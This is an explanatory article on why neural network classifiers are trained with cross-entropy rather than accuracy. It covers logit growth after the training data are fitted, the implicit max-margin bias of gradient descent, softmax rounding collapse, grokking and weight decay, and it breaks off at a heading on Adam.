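# What cross-entropy rewards beyond accuracy, and whether training pursues it

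## Accuracy, cross-entropy and what only one of them rewards

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of examples to which it gives the right class, but they seldom train a neural network classifier by maximizing accuracy. Instead, they minimize cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability the network gives to the right class. Cross-entropy is a loss, a number that training is designed to reduce, and *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) counts it among the most widely used losses in deep learning.

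Accuracy and cross-entropy mostly improve together, which makes cross-entropy a useful substitute for accuracy in training. But cross-entropy can keep falling after a network classifies every training example correctly, and further training then changes the network in ways that don't affect its accuracy on those examples. Researchers have studied these changes, and some have asked whether they show that training pursues cross-entropy itself.

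### From scores to probabilities

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute one raw score per class for each input. These scores are called logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest one. Here z_k is the logit of class k, and y is the right class. The prediction is correct if z_y exceeds every other logit, however slightly. The margin is z_y minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. If three classes have logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is right, the margin is 2. A negative margin means a wrong prediction.

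The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding the same number to all three logits does not change these probabilities, because the common factor cancels. Doubling the logits keeps the order but makes the probabilities more extreme, giving 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence.

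The cross-entropy of a single example is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the right class and log is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The cross-entropy of a dataset is the average over its examples.

Accuracy and cross-entropy both depend on the dataset they are computed on. The training data are the examples used to set the network's weights. The test data are examples held back until after training, so that a network can't score well just by memorizing answers. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes fitting the training data as only an intermediate goal; the aim is to predict accurately on new examples from the same source.

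### Why accuracy has almost no usable gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the procedure computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the gradient isn't zero, the procedure moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats.

On ten training examples, accuracy can take only eleven values, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, so as the weights vary it stays flat and then jumps. Grosse explains in *Training a Classifier*, a set of university lecture notes, that unless an example lies exactly on the boundary between two classes, a small enough change to a weight alters no prediction. The derivative is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. On the boundary itself, the derivative does not exist. Other methods do little better. According to *Optimization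 for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, finding the weights with the fewest expected errors is typically intractable even for a linear classifier, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Grosse mentions that a reinforcement-learning algorithm can minimize the error directly, but far less efficiently than gradient descent minimizes a smooth loss.

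Cross-entropy has a slope everywhere, and a simple one. Substituting the softmax formula into −log p_y gives

L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Now differentiate with respect to one logit, z_k. The first term contributes −1 if k is the right class and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k again. So

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

where the target t_k is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class. The gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the target. If a descent step could act on the logits directly, it would raise the right class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lower each wrong logit in proportion to that class's own probability. (Real steps act on the weights, and the chain rule carries the same signal back to them.) Since softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1 while the logits are finite, the push never quite reaches zero.

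Grosse first tries squared error, applied to a probability, and finds that although it is smooth, it fails on the worst mistakes. If a two-class model gives the right class a probability of 0.0067, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the logit is only about −0.0066, so a badly misclassified example barely affects training. The cross-entropy gradient for the same example is −0.9933. Cross-entropy also distinguishes between giving the right class a probability of 0.01 (a loss of 4.6) and 0.00001 (a loss of 11.5), although accuracy counts both simply as errors.

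### Two worked examples

With two classes, the loss on one example depends only on the margin m, and the softmax formula reduces to log(1 + exp(−m)). Three margins, all positive, give the following values:

| Margin | Probability of the right class | Cross-entropy | Remaining push on the right logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | right |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | right |
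| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | right |

Accuracy is the same in every row, but cross-entropy falls by a factor of nearly 400 from the top row to the bottom. The push to widen the margin shrinks along with cross-entropy, so most of the possible gain comes while the margin is still small.

In the second case, accuracy and cross-entropy rank two classifiers in opposite orders. There are ten examples, again in two classes. One classifier gets all ten right, but gives the right class a probability of only 0.55 each time, so its cross-entropy is −log 0.55, or 0.598. The other gets nine right with a probability of 0.99 and the tenth wrong, with 0.1 on the true class. The nine contribute about 0.010 each to the total and the mistake contributes 2.303, for an average of 0.239. The classifier with 90% accuracy therefore has well under half the cross-entropy of the one with 100%.

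### Surplus pressure

Widening the margin from 2 to 8 in the first example lowered the loss without changing accuracy. A surplus pressure is a push from the training loss towards a change like this, which leaves training accuracy the same. The ten-example comparison is a different case because accuracy falls there. Surplus pressure takes three forms, which concern the scale of the logits, the position of the boundary between classes, and the features the network computes.

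The simplest thing that cross-entropy rewards and accuracy does not is the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number above one changes the loss but not the predicted labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, split any change in cross-entropy into a part due to the overall size of the logits and a part due to their direction, which is the pattern that remains after dividing by that size. Predicted labels depend only on the direction. Increasing the scale lowers the loss on correctly classified examples and eventually raises it on misclassified ones. In a two-class problem, quadrupling the logits moves a correctly classified example from a margin of 2 to 8 and reduces its loss from 0.127 to 0.0003, while a misclassified example moves from −1 to −4 and its loss rises from 1.31 to 4.02. A few confident mistakes can therefore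 keep the scale from growing. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the training data, nothing in the loss limits the scale, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier's weights then grow without limit.

Cross-entropy can also differ between boundaries that give the same accuracy. Suppose a classifier sorts objects by a single measurement, and the training data consist of one object of class A at −1 and one of class B at 3. Any threshold between them classifies both correctly. Let each object's margin be its distance from the threshold. A threshold at 1, midway, gives both objects a margin of 2 and an average cross-entropy of 0.127. A threshold at 2.5 gives margins of 3.5 and 0.5, and the average rises to 0.252, because the loss on the object with the smaller margin rises by more than the loss on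 the other falls. Soudry and colleagues point out that when a large network has more parameters than training examples, many settings of its weights minimize the training loss, and most of them would do badly on new data.

Two networks, or two mechanisms inside the same network, can use different features to reach the same answers on the training data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe tasks in which one internal mechanism memorizes the training examples while another computes the general rule. Either is enough for perfect training accuracy. In their account, cross-entropy pushes the logits up while weight decay, an added penalty on the size of the weights, favors small weights, so the mechanism that produces larger logits from smaller weights displaces the other. The preference therefore comes from cross-entropy and weight decay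 together.

### Surplus on the training data, not on the test data

A pressure that is surplus for training accuracy may affect test accuracy a good deal. In the threshold example, if a new object at 2 belongs to class B, only the threshold at 1 classifies it correctly, and if it belongs to class A, only the threshold at 2.5 does. The definition does not determine whether the pressure helps.

Continuing to train after a classifier has fit its training data is usually expected to improve its accuracy on new examples. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* reports that test error often keeps falling long after training error reaches zero, and attributes this to the classifier pushing the classes further apart, which makes it more robust. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass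 through the training data, error on held-out examples fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while cross-entropy on the same examples rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Continued training on examples the network already classified correctly seems to explain only part of the drop in error. Over the first 400 passes, training error was still falling, from 4% to 0.07%, and held-out error reached 9.1%. The remaining 3,600 passes, when almost no training errors were left, lowered held-out error by another 0.2 points.

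On other tasks the pressure does harm. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, such as addition modulo 113, using a fraction of the possible sums. Once the networks had fitted that fraction perfectly, the updates lined up closely with the direction that only scales the logits. Removing the component of each update that enlarges the existing weights let the networks solve the unseen sums without the usual long delay. These are small artificial problems, chosen because they are easy to memorize, and part of the damage came from the computer's rounding errors once the logits had grown very large. The experiment shows that surplus pressure can get in the way of generalization, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with photographs or text.

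### Two reasons for using cross-entropy

Textbooks and lecture courses justify cross-entropy in two ways. The first treats it as a stand-in for accuracy. Grosse introduces it as a surrogate loss, which replaces a loss "we trust" with one that is trusted less but is easier to optimize. On this view, the designer lowers cross-entropy hoping that the error rate will fall too.

*Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (2026) supports this hope with a short proof linking cross-entropy to accuracy. If the classifier gets an example wrong, some wrong class has a logit at least as high as the right one. The right class then has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least log 2, about 0.693. If every training example has a loss below 0.693, training accuracy is therefore 100%. Since each mistake adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, the error rate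 can be no higher than the average cross-entropy divided by 0.693. In the ten-example comparison, this guarantees an error rate of at most 34% for the classifier with one mistake and at most 86% for the classifier with none. Both bounds are correct, but they are too loose to rank the two classifiers correctly by accuracy.

A more general theory deals with expected losses over the whole population of examples. As *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) explains, a surrogate loss is "classification calibrated" if reaching its lowest possible value also means reaching the lowest possible error rate. This property concerns the optimum, and it requires a family of models rich enough to contain the best predictor. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) show in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* that if cross-entropy is within ε of its best value, the error rate is within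 a constant times √ε of its own. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives the constant as √2. In the simplest case, where a correction term for the limits of the model family vanishes, the bound allows up to 20 points of excess error when excess cross-entropy is 0.02, and up to 2 points when it is 0.0002. Cross-entropy is therefore a reliable surrogate for the error rate near the optimum, but further away it may allow a lot of error.

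The second justification is based on how well the network's probabilities fit the data, rather than on accuracy. If the examples are independent, the probability that the network gives to all the observed labels is the product of its probabilities for each. Choosing weights to make this product as large as possible is called maximum likelihood. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign and dividing by the number of examples gives cross-entropy. The weights that minimize cross-entropy are therefore the ones that maximize the product.

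Cross-entropy also has a property that makes it suitable for grading forecasts. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class A 70% of the time, and that a classifier reports a probability p for class A. Its expected cross-entropy is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.7, where the expected loss is 0.611. Reporting 0.55 costs 0.658, reporting 0.9 costs 0.765, and reporting 0.99 costs 1.389. All four reports lead to the same prediction, A, and to the same accuracy of 70%. The result holds for any number of classes: Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite it as standard that expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the model recovers the true conditional probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule with a unique best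 report of this kind "strictly proper". (They score forecasts so that higher is better; much of the later literature, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, reverses the sign, which brings it into line with a loss.)

This is true of the expected loss, but not necessarily of the average loss over the training data. In a training set each input typically appears once, with one label, so the observed frequency of that label for that input is 100%. The average loss is therefore lowest when the network gives each observed label a probability of 1, even if the true probability is 0.7. A network flexible enough to treat every example separately can approach that certainty.

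*Deep learning*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, compares the two justifications and strongly favours the second. The first treats cross-entropy as a differentiable stand-in for accuracy, since a small loss requires a large probability on the right class, which requires that class to have the largest logit. The chapter gives this argument but calls the exercise a waste of time, and says that those who care only about accuracy "pluck out of thin air" a differentiable loss and hope for the best. It argues instead that neural networks are probability models and should be evaluated by the likelihood they give to the data, which makes cross-entropy more than a stand-in for accuracy.

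Both justifications support training with the same formula, but they can lead to different judgments of the result. In the CIFAR-10 run, the held-out error fell while the held-out cross-entropy more than doubled. Soudry and colleagues, who judge by the error, say the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse. By the standard of the Cambridge notes, the model did get worse, because its probabilities had become a worse fit to examples it had not seen.

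## Logits that keep growing after every training example is right

Once a classifier makes no training mistakes, as noted earlier, nothing in cross-entropy limits the scale of its logits. Varma and colleagues give a short proof that a larger scale always lowers the loss. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_y) turns the loss on one example into

L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y))

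If the prediction is right, every difference z_j − z_y is negative. Multiplying the logits by a number above one makes each difference more negative, so every exponential shrinks and the loss falls. This is true at every scale, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite logits make it exactly zero.

### Conflicting labels give a finite minimum

The proof needs every prediction to be right, which is impossible if the training data contain the same input under different labels. Suppose one input appears ten times, eight times with label A and twice with label B. Let d be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The average loss over the ten copies is

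0.8 log(1 + exp(−d)) + 0.2 log(1 + exp(d))

As in the earlier forecasting example, the loss is lowest when the probability given to A matches A's frequency, here 0.8. That requires exp(d) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the best gap is log 4, or about 1.39. Widening the gap further raises the loss on the two B labels by more than it lowers the loss on the eight A labels. If an input appears only once, with label A, there is no B label to offset the reduction, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

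| Gap between the logits of A and B | Average loss with eight A labels and two B labels | Loss with a single A label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.313 |
| 1.39 (log 4) | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.649 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 1.007 | 0.007 |

Accuracy on the repeated input is 80% at every positive gap, so the pressure to widen the gap from 1 to log 4 also doesn't improve accuracy. This pressure stops once the gap reaches log 4.

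Photographs rarely repeat exactly in a training set, but short stretches of text do. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) studied next-token prediction, where the label for a stretch of text is the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. "She is excellent at her role as a" might precede "doctor" in one document and "lawyer" in another, but never "run". The paper analyzed a linear model with enough parameters to match these frequencies. If two tokens both follow a text in the training data, the gap between their logits settles at the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, which is log 4 if one follows the text four times as often as the other. The gap between either of them and a token that never follows the text grows without limit, because softmax cannot give any token a probability of exactly zero. Repeated inputs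 therefore stop only some of the gaps between logits from growing.

### The direction in which the weights grow

Multiplying a linear classifier's weights by a positive number changes none of its predictions. If the weights grow forever, only the direction in which they grow determines the boundary between the classes. Soudry and colleagues worked out that direction for gradient descent.

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each number in the input x by a weight and adds up the products to get w·x. It predicts one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. To simplify the algebra, we can flip the sign of every input in the second class, so that w·x is the margin for every training example and is positive when the example is classified correctly. On separable data, some weight vector gives every example a positive margin, and moving the weights in its direction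 always lowers the loss, so the gradient isn't zero at any finite point. Gradient descent with a small enough step size still drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if every margin goes to infinity.

The theorem gives the weights after t steps as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. As t increases, the first term dominates and the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ. The max-margin classifier has this same direction, because the shortest vector that achieves a given smallest margin also has the largest such margin for its length. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, solve for this boundary directly.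 Gradient descent finds it even though the loss has no term for the length of the weights or the distance to the boundary. The starting point doesn't affect the limiting direction. Soudry and colleagues prove a matching result for cross-entropy with more than two classes, again for almost all separable datasets.

The paper's small example dataset helps explain the idea of the proof. In one class, the two examples nearest the boundary are at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). The nearest two in the other class are the negatives of these points, so they coincide with the first pair after the sign flip.

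The proof starts from the fact that all margins grow. At a large margin m, the push from an example, 1/(1 + exp(m)), is almost exactly exp(−m). Because of this exponential tail, a small difference in margin changes the push a lot. If the weights are (10, 0), the example at (0.5, 1.5) has a margin of 5 and the one at (1.5, 0.5) has a margin of 15, so the nearer example pushes exp(10), or about 22,000, times as hard. Each step of gradient descent adds the examples to the weights in proportion to their pushes, so this step adds an almost pure multiple of (0.5, 1.5) and turns the weights towards the second coordinate. If the weights are (5, 5), both margins are 10 and the two examples push equally hard. Their sum points along (1, 1), so the weights get longer without turning. As the margins grow, examples further from the boundary contribute less and less compared with the nearest ones.

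In general, the weights end up as a sum of the nearest examples, with nonnegative coefficients. For a linear classifier, this condition is enough to identify the max-margin direction. The logarithmic growth comes from the same exponential tail. Once the direction has settled, the smallest margin m grows at a rate proportional to exp(−m). The function log t grows this way because its slope, 1/t, equals exp(−log t). This sketch assumes that the direction settles. The full proof establishes this by bounding what remains after subtracting ŵ log t from the weights.

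### A fast-falling loss and a slow-moving boundary

The theorem implies that the training loss converges much faster than the boundary. After t steps, the loss falls as 1/t, while the gap between the normalized margin and its largest possible value shrinks as 1/log t. Ignoring constant factors, going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by a thousand but only halves the gap. Halving the gap again would require training for a trillion steps. The boundary can therefore still be moving when the training loss is close to zero.

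The loss on held-out examples can rise at the same time. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the max-margin classifier gets at least one example wrong in the validation set (the held-out data used to monitor training), the total validation loss grows at least as fast as log t. The loss on a badly misclassified example is roughly the size of its negative margin, which grows in proportion to the weights. If ŵ gives the example a margin of −0.5, its loss is about 3.5 after a thousand steps and 6.9 after a million, again ignoring the remainder. Meanwhile, the boundary may still be improving on other held-out examples.

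The fuller record of their CIFAR-10 run follows much the same pattern. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epoch | Length of the last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
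| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The weights grow almost logarithmically, and 3.5 times the logarithm of the epoch number matches every length in the table to within 6%. The training loss fell much faster than the predicted 1/t, dropping by a factor of about 3,000 while the number of epochs rose by a factor of 80. An exact match would be surprising, because the theorem is about linear classifiers and this network was still making training errors for at least the first 400 epochs.

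The validation loss rose roughly in proportion to the weights. If the mistakes accounted for the entire validation loss, the average loss per mistake would have been 4.2 at epoch 50 and 13.3 at epoch 4,000. The network made fewer mistakes but gave the right class a much lower probability when it made them.

### Deep networks

The theorem applies to a deep network only in special cases, such as when training changes just the last layer and the features feeding into it stay fixed. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended much of it to networks in which every layer learns. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its logits by c^L. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants added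 to a layer's output), and L is then the number of layers. Their normalized margin is the smallest margin on the training data divided by the length of the weight vector raised to the power L.

Lyu and Li assume that the training loss, summed over all examples, eventually drops below log 2, at which point the network classifies every training example correctly. They prove that from then on the loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls. The smoothed version replaces the smallest margin with a formula in which every example counts, and those with the smallest margins count most. The true normalized margin can fall temporarily, but the difference between it and the smoothed one goes to zero as the weights grow.

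The length of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/L), where L is the number of layers, so the weights of a deeper network grow more slowly. But the logits scale with that length to the power L, so they grow as log t at any depth. The loss falls as 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)), which reduces to the 1/t that Soudry and colleagues found when there is one layer.

For deep networks, the conclusion about the final direction is weaker than for linear classifiers. Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights settle into satisfies the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions for maximizing the normalized margin. For a linear classifier, only the largest-margin direction satisfies these conditions, but a deep network can have several such directions, and Lyu and Li say it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent ends at one with a smaller margin. They also left open whether the direction settles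 at all, having found a smooth homogeneous function whose weights keep circling. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that it does settle for a broad class of homogeneous models.

Some common networks still fall outside these proofs. Bias terms break homogeneity, and for ReLU networks Lyu and Li's proof covers only gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In their experiments, though, convolutional networks behaved alike with and without bias terms. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the normalized margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the training data. With a constant step size it rose slowly, reaching about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When Lyu and Li enlarged the steps as the loss shrank, it reached about 0.0012. They also measured how far they had to alter an image to change the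 prediction. This distance increased noticeably on both training and test images, so continued training was moving the boundary as well as enlarging the logits.

### Steps that only scale the logits

Tasks differ in how much of late training goes into scaling the logits and how much into moving the decision boundary. In the arithmetic tasks that Prieto and colleagues studied, most of it went into scaling. They call a training step "naïve loss minimization" when it lowers the training loss by multiplying every logit, on every input, by the same number above one. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by the same number above one has exactly this effect on the logits. If the network has three layers, for example, multiplying every weight by 1.01 multiplies the logits by about 1.03. In many non-homogeneous networks, scaling up only the last layer's weights also scales all the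 logits equally.

Prieto and colleagues measured how closely training followed this direction by computing its cosine similarity with the weight updates, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. After the networks had fitted their training sums, the similarity rose as high as 0.9 in the output layers. At that value, the part of the update perpendicular to the weights is about 44% as long as the whole update.

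The linear theorem predicts this kind of alignment. If the weights are close to ŵ log t, each further step adds about ŵ/t, which points in the same direction. The small perpendicular part of each step keeps improving the boundary, and would continue to do so with unlimited time and exact arithmetic, but computer arithmetic is not exact.

### Rounding errors that end learning

Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all the logits before taking exponentials to compute softmax. For a confident correct prediction, the right class then contributes exactly 1 to the sum, and the wrong classes together contribute a tiny number, exp(−m). Here m is the ordinary margin when there are two classes and somewhat smaller when there are more, because it counts all the wrong logits together. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so once exp(−m) is small enough, the computer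 rounds the sum to 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put the threshold at m = 16.6 in single precision, 36.7 in double precision and only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Beyond the threshold, the computed loss is exactly zero and training stops pushing the right logit up, although it still pushes the wrong logits down slightly.

Prieto and colleagues call this "Softmax Collapse" and found that it stopped networks from learning the rule behind the sums. When they trained on 40% of the possible sums modulo 113, in single precision and without weight decay, accuracy on the remaining sums stayed at chance. With more training data, accuracy rose until the rounding errors set in, and double precision let it rise for longer. They also took a network that was learning the rule and removed the gradient for the right class from epoch 6,000 onward.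 Learning stopped then too, which is good evidence that the missing gradient was the cause.

A further test replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. The networks then learned the rule without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. Large weights alone therefore do not prevent a network from learning the rule.

The missing gradient also causes trouble with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Barron and colleagues explain that this average decays while the gradients round to zero. If an example then slips back below the threshold, Adam divides its restored gradient by a very small number and takes a huge step. In one of their tasks without weight decay, such a step reduced test accuracy from 61% to 23%. When they rewrote the softmax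 calculation so that it never adds the tiny number to 1, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. Cross-entropy itself thus makes the logits grow, and the way software calculates it turns that growth into a collapse in accuracy.

### Removing the scaling component

Prieto and colleagues call the optimizer with which they removed the scaling component ⊥Grad. If θ is the vector of weights and g the gradient, it replaces g with

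g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ)) θ

which is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the weights. Unless this part is zero, a small enough step along it still lowers the loss. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned subtraction modulo 113 with this optimizer and reached 100% accuracy on unseen examples within 400 iterations, without weight decay. The long delay that usually precedes this in ordinary training is characteristic of "grokking", in which a network masters new examples only well after fitting its training examples.

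The optimizer changes how both the weights and the logits grow, so this result doesn't show which of them causes the delay. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the two by holding the total length of the weights fixed and dividing the logits by an adjustable constant before computing the loss. In a small network learning addition modulo 59, holding the weights 15% longer raised the time to learn the rule from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Keeping the longer weights but dividing the logits to restore their original scale removed 83% of the extra time, and 89% for addition modulo 97. The time needed to fit the training examples barely changed, so the intervention did not simply speed up all learning. On these tasks, longer weights delay learning the rule mostly because they produce larger logits.

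The benefit largely disappears on more ordinary tasks. Prieto and colleagues trained a standard image network with and without the scaling component. Removing the component left test accuracy at 87.2% on CIFAR-10, raised it from 60.0% to 62.7% on CIFAR-100, and lowered it from 69.3% to 69.0% on ImageNet. In a small language model, it lowered top-five accuracy at predicting the next token from 60.5% to 59.6%. These training runs were shorter relative to the difficulty of the task, and the baselines already used some weight decay, so scaling probably had less chance to dominate training.

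### Squared error and weight decay

Cross-entropy rewards larger logits without limit because it has no target value for them. Squared error applied directly to the logits does have a target, typically 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and it penalizes any departure. A classifier with two classes and logits of exactly 1 and 0 has a squared error of 0. Doubling its logits raises the squared error to 1 but lowers the cross-entropy from 0.313 to 0.127. (Squared error applied to a softmax probability, as in the earlier example of a badly misclassified input, gives the logits no finite target, because the probability reaches 1 only in the limit.) The outcome of training differs as a result. Soudry and colleagues point out that when a linear model has many exact solutions under squared error, gradient descent starting from zero stops at the one with the shortest weights.

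Prieto and colleagues use this difference to explain why other researchers had seen grokking without weight decay under squared error. The explanation is incomplete, since their networks with more than one hidden layer still failed to generalize in the same settings. Truong's experiments also point to an influence other than logit scale. Under squared error, the logit scale stayed close to its target whatever constant divided the logits. Holding the weight norm 15% larger still made learning the rule take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, compared with 3.4 times under cross-entropy.

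Weight decay restores a finite minimum differently, by penalizing large weights. Take a single example whose margin equals a single weight w, and add a penalty of (λ/2)w² to its cross-entropy. The total loss is lowest where the rate at which cross-entropy falls as w grows, 1/(1 + exp(w)), equals the rate at which the penalty rises, λw. The margin there is about 3.4 for λ = 0.01, 5.2 for λ = 0.001, and 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. Making the penalty ten times weaker adds only about 2 to the margin, because the first rate shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) describes a similar effect for penalties on the logits themselves, which replace unbounded margin growth with a finite optimum for each example.

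A weak penalty limits the scale of the weights without changing their direction much. Soudry and colleagues cite a result by Rosset and colleagues that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction of the best weights approaches the same max-margin direction that gradient descent reaches without a penalty. At a fixed penalty strength, the two directions generally differ.

In the arithmetic tasks, weight decay directly opposes naïve loss minimization, because it shrinks the weights along the same line on which scaling enlarges them. Prieto and colleagues argue that this is why it so reliably leads to grokking, and why the improvement comes late. Early on, enlarging the logits reduces the cross-entropy by more than it increases the weight penalty. The rest of the gradient takes over only when this is no longer true. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, but too much kept the network from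 learning the rule fully, and even the best setting was slower than ⊥Grad.

Under Adam, the limit on the margins also depends on ε, a small constant that the optimizer adds when dividing by the average gradient size. This division keeps the steps large as the gradients shrink, until the gradients become comparable to ε. Barron and colleagues calculate that with weight decay the margins should stop growing near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 at the usual setting of 10⁻⁸. With their corrected softmax, they measured 17.9. When they set ε to zero, weight decay no longer stopped the growth, and the margins rose to about 81, where the gradients became too small for the computer to represent. They note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

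## Whether the loss or the optimizer chooses the boundary

Soudry and colleagues proved their max-margin theorem for gradient descent on losses like cross-entropy, and the result depends on both the optimizer and the loss. On separable data, cross-entropy approaches zero as the weights grow in any direction that classifies every training example correctly. Cross-entropy can rank any two finite settings of the weights, but it has no minimum that would favor one of these directions over the others. The optimizer's tendency to follow a particular direction is called its implicit bias.

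### One dataset, three boundaries

Suppose the training data consist of one object of class A at (2, 1) and one of class B at (−2, −1). For a linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂), both objects have a margin of 2w₁ + w₂. The weights (4, 2) give a margin of 10 and a loss of 0.000045. The weights (3.16, 3.16) have the same Euclidean length but give a margin of 9.5 and a loss of 0.000076. Among weights of equal length, cross-entropy is lowest in the direction (2, 1), which is the max-margin direction.

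But there are other ways to measure the size of the weights. If no single weight may exceed 4, the best choice is (4, 4), with a margin of 12. If the absolute values may add up to at most 6, the best choice is (6, 0), also with a margin of 12. Cross-entropy has no term for the size of the weights, so it doesn't favor any of these measures.

The training method supplies one. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, and the size can be measured in any norm. In the Euclidean norm, this is ordinary gradient descent. In the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value among the entries, every weight moves by the same amount and only the signs of the gradient matter. In the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, only the weight with the largest gradient moves. Starting from zero, the three methods reach different boundaries on the example data:

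| Norm | Direction of the weights | New object at (1, −1.5) | New object at (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (2, 1) | A | B |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | B | B |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0) | A | A |

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that steepest descent in any norm drives a linear classifier toward the largest margin relative to that norm. The result holds from any starting point, provided the data are separable, the loss is exponential and the steps are small enough.

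The proof compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the weights grow. Let γ be the largest possible margin for weights of size 1 in the chosen norm, and let L be the sum of exp(−margin) over the examples. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the gradient, measured in the dual norm, is at least γL. A small step of size s therefore raises −log L by at least about γs, while the size of the weights grows by at most s. The smallest margin is always at least −log L, so in the long run the ratio of the smallest margin to the size of the weights is at least γ. This ratio can't exceed γ for any classifier, so it converges to γ.

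Squared error does not lead to such a simple rule. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example in which steepest descent on squared error reaches different solutions depending on the step size, and even tiny steps miss the solution with the smallest norm. Early steps can permanently affect the solution under squared error because the weights converge to a finite point. With an exponential loss, the weights grow without bound, and the later steps of steepest descent eventually outweigh the early ones. AdaGrad, which divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, is an exception because that sum stays finite on separable data, so the early gradients keep influencing the direction of the weights.

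### Why the results on Adam disagree

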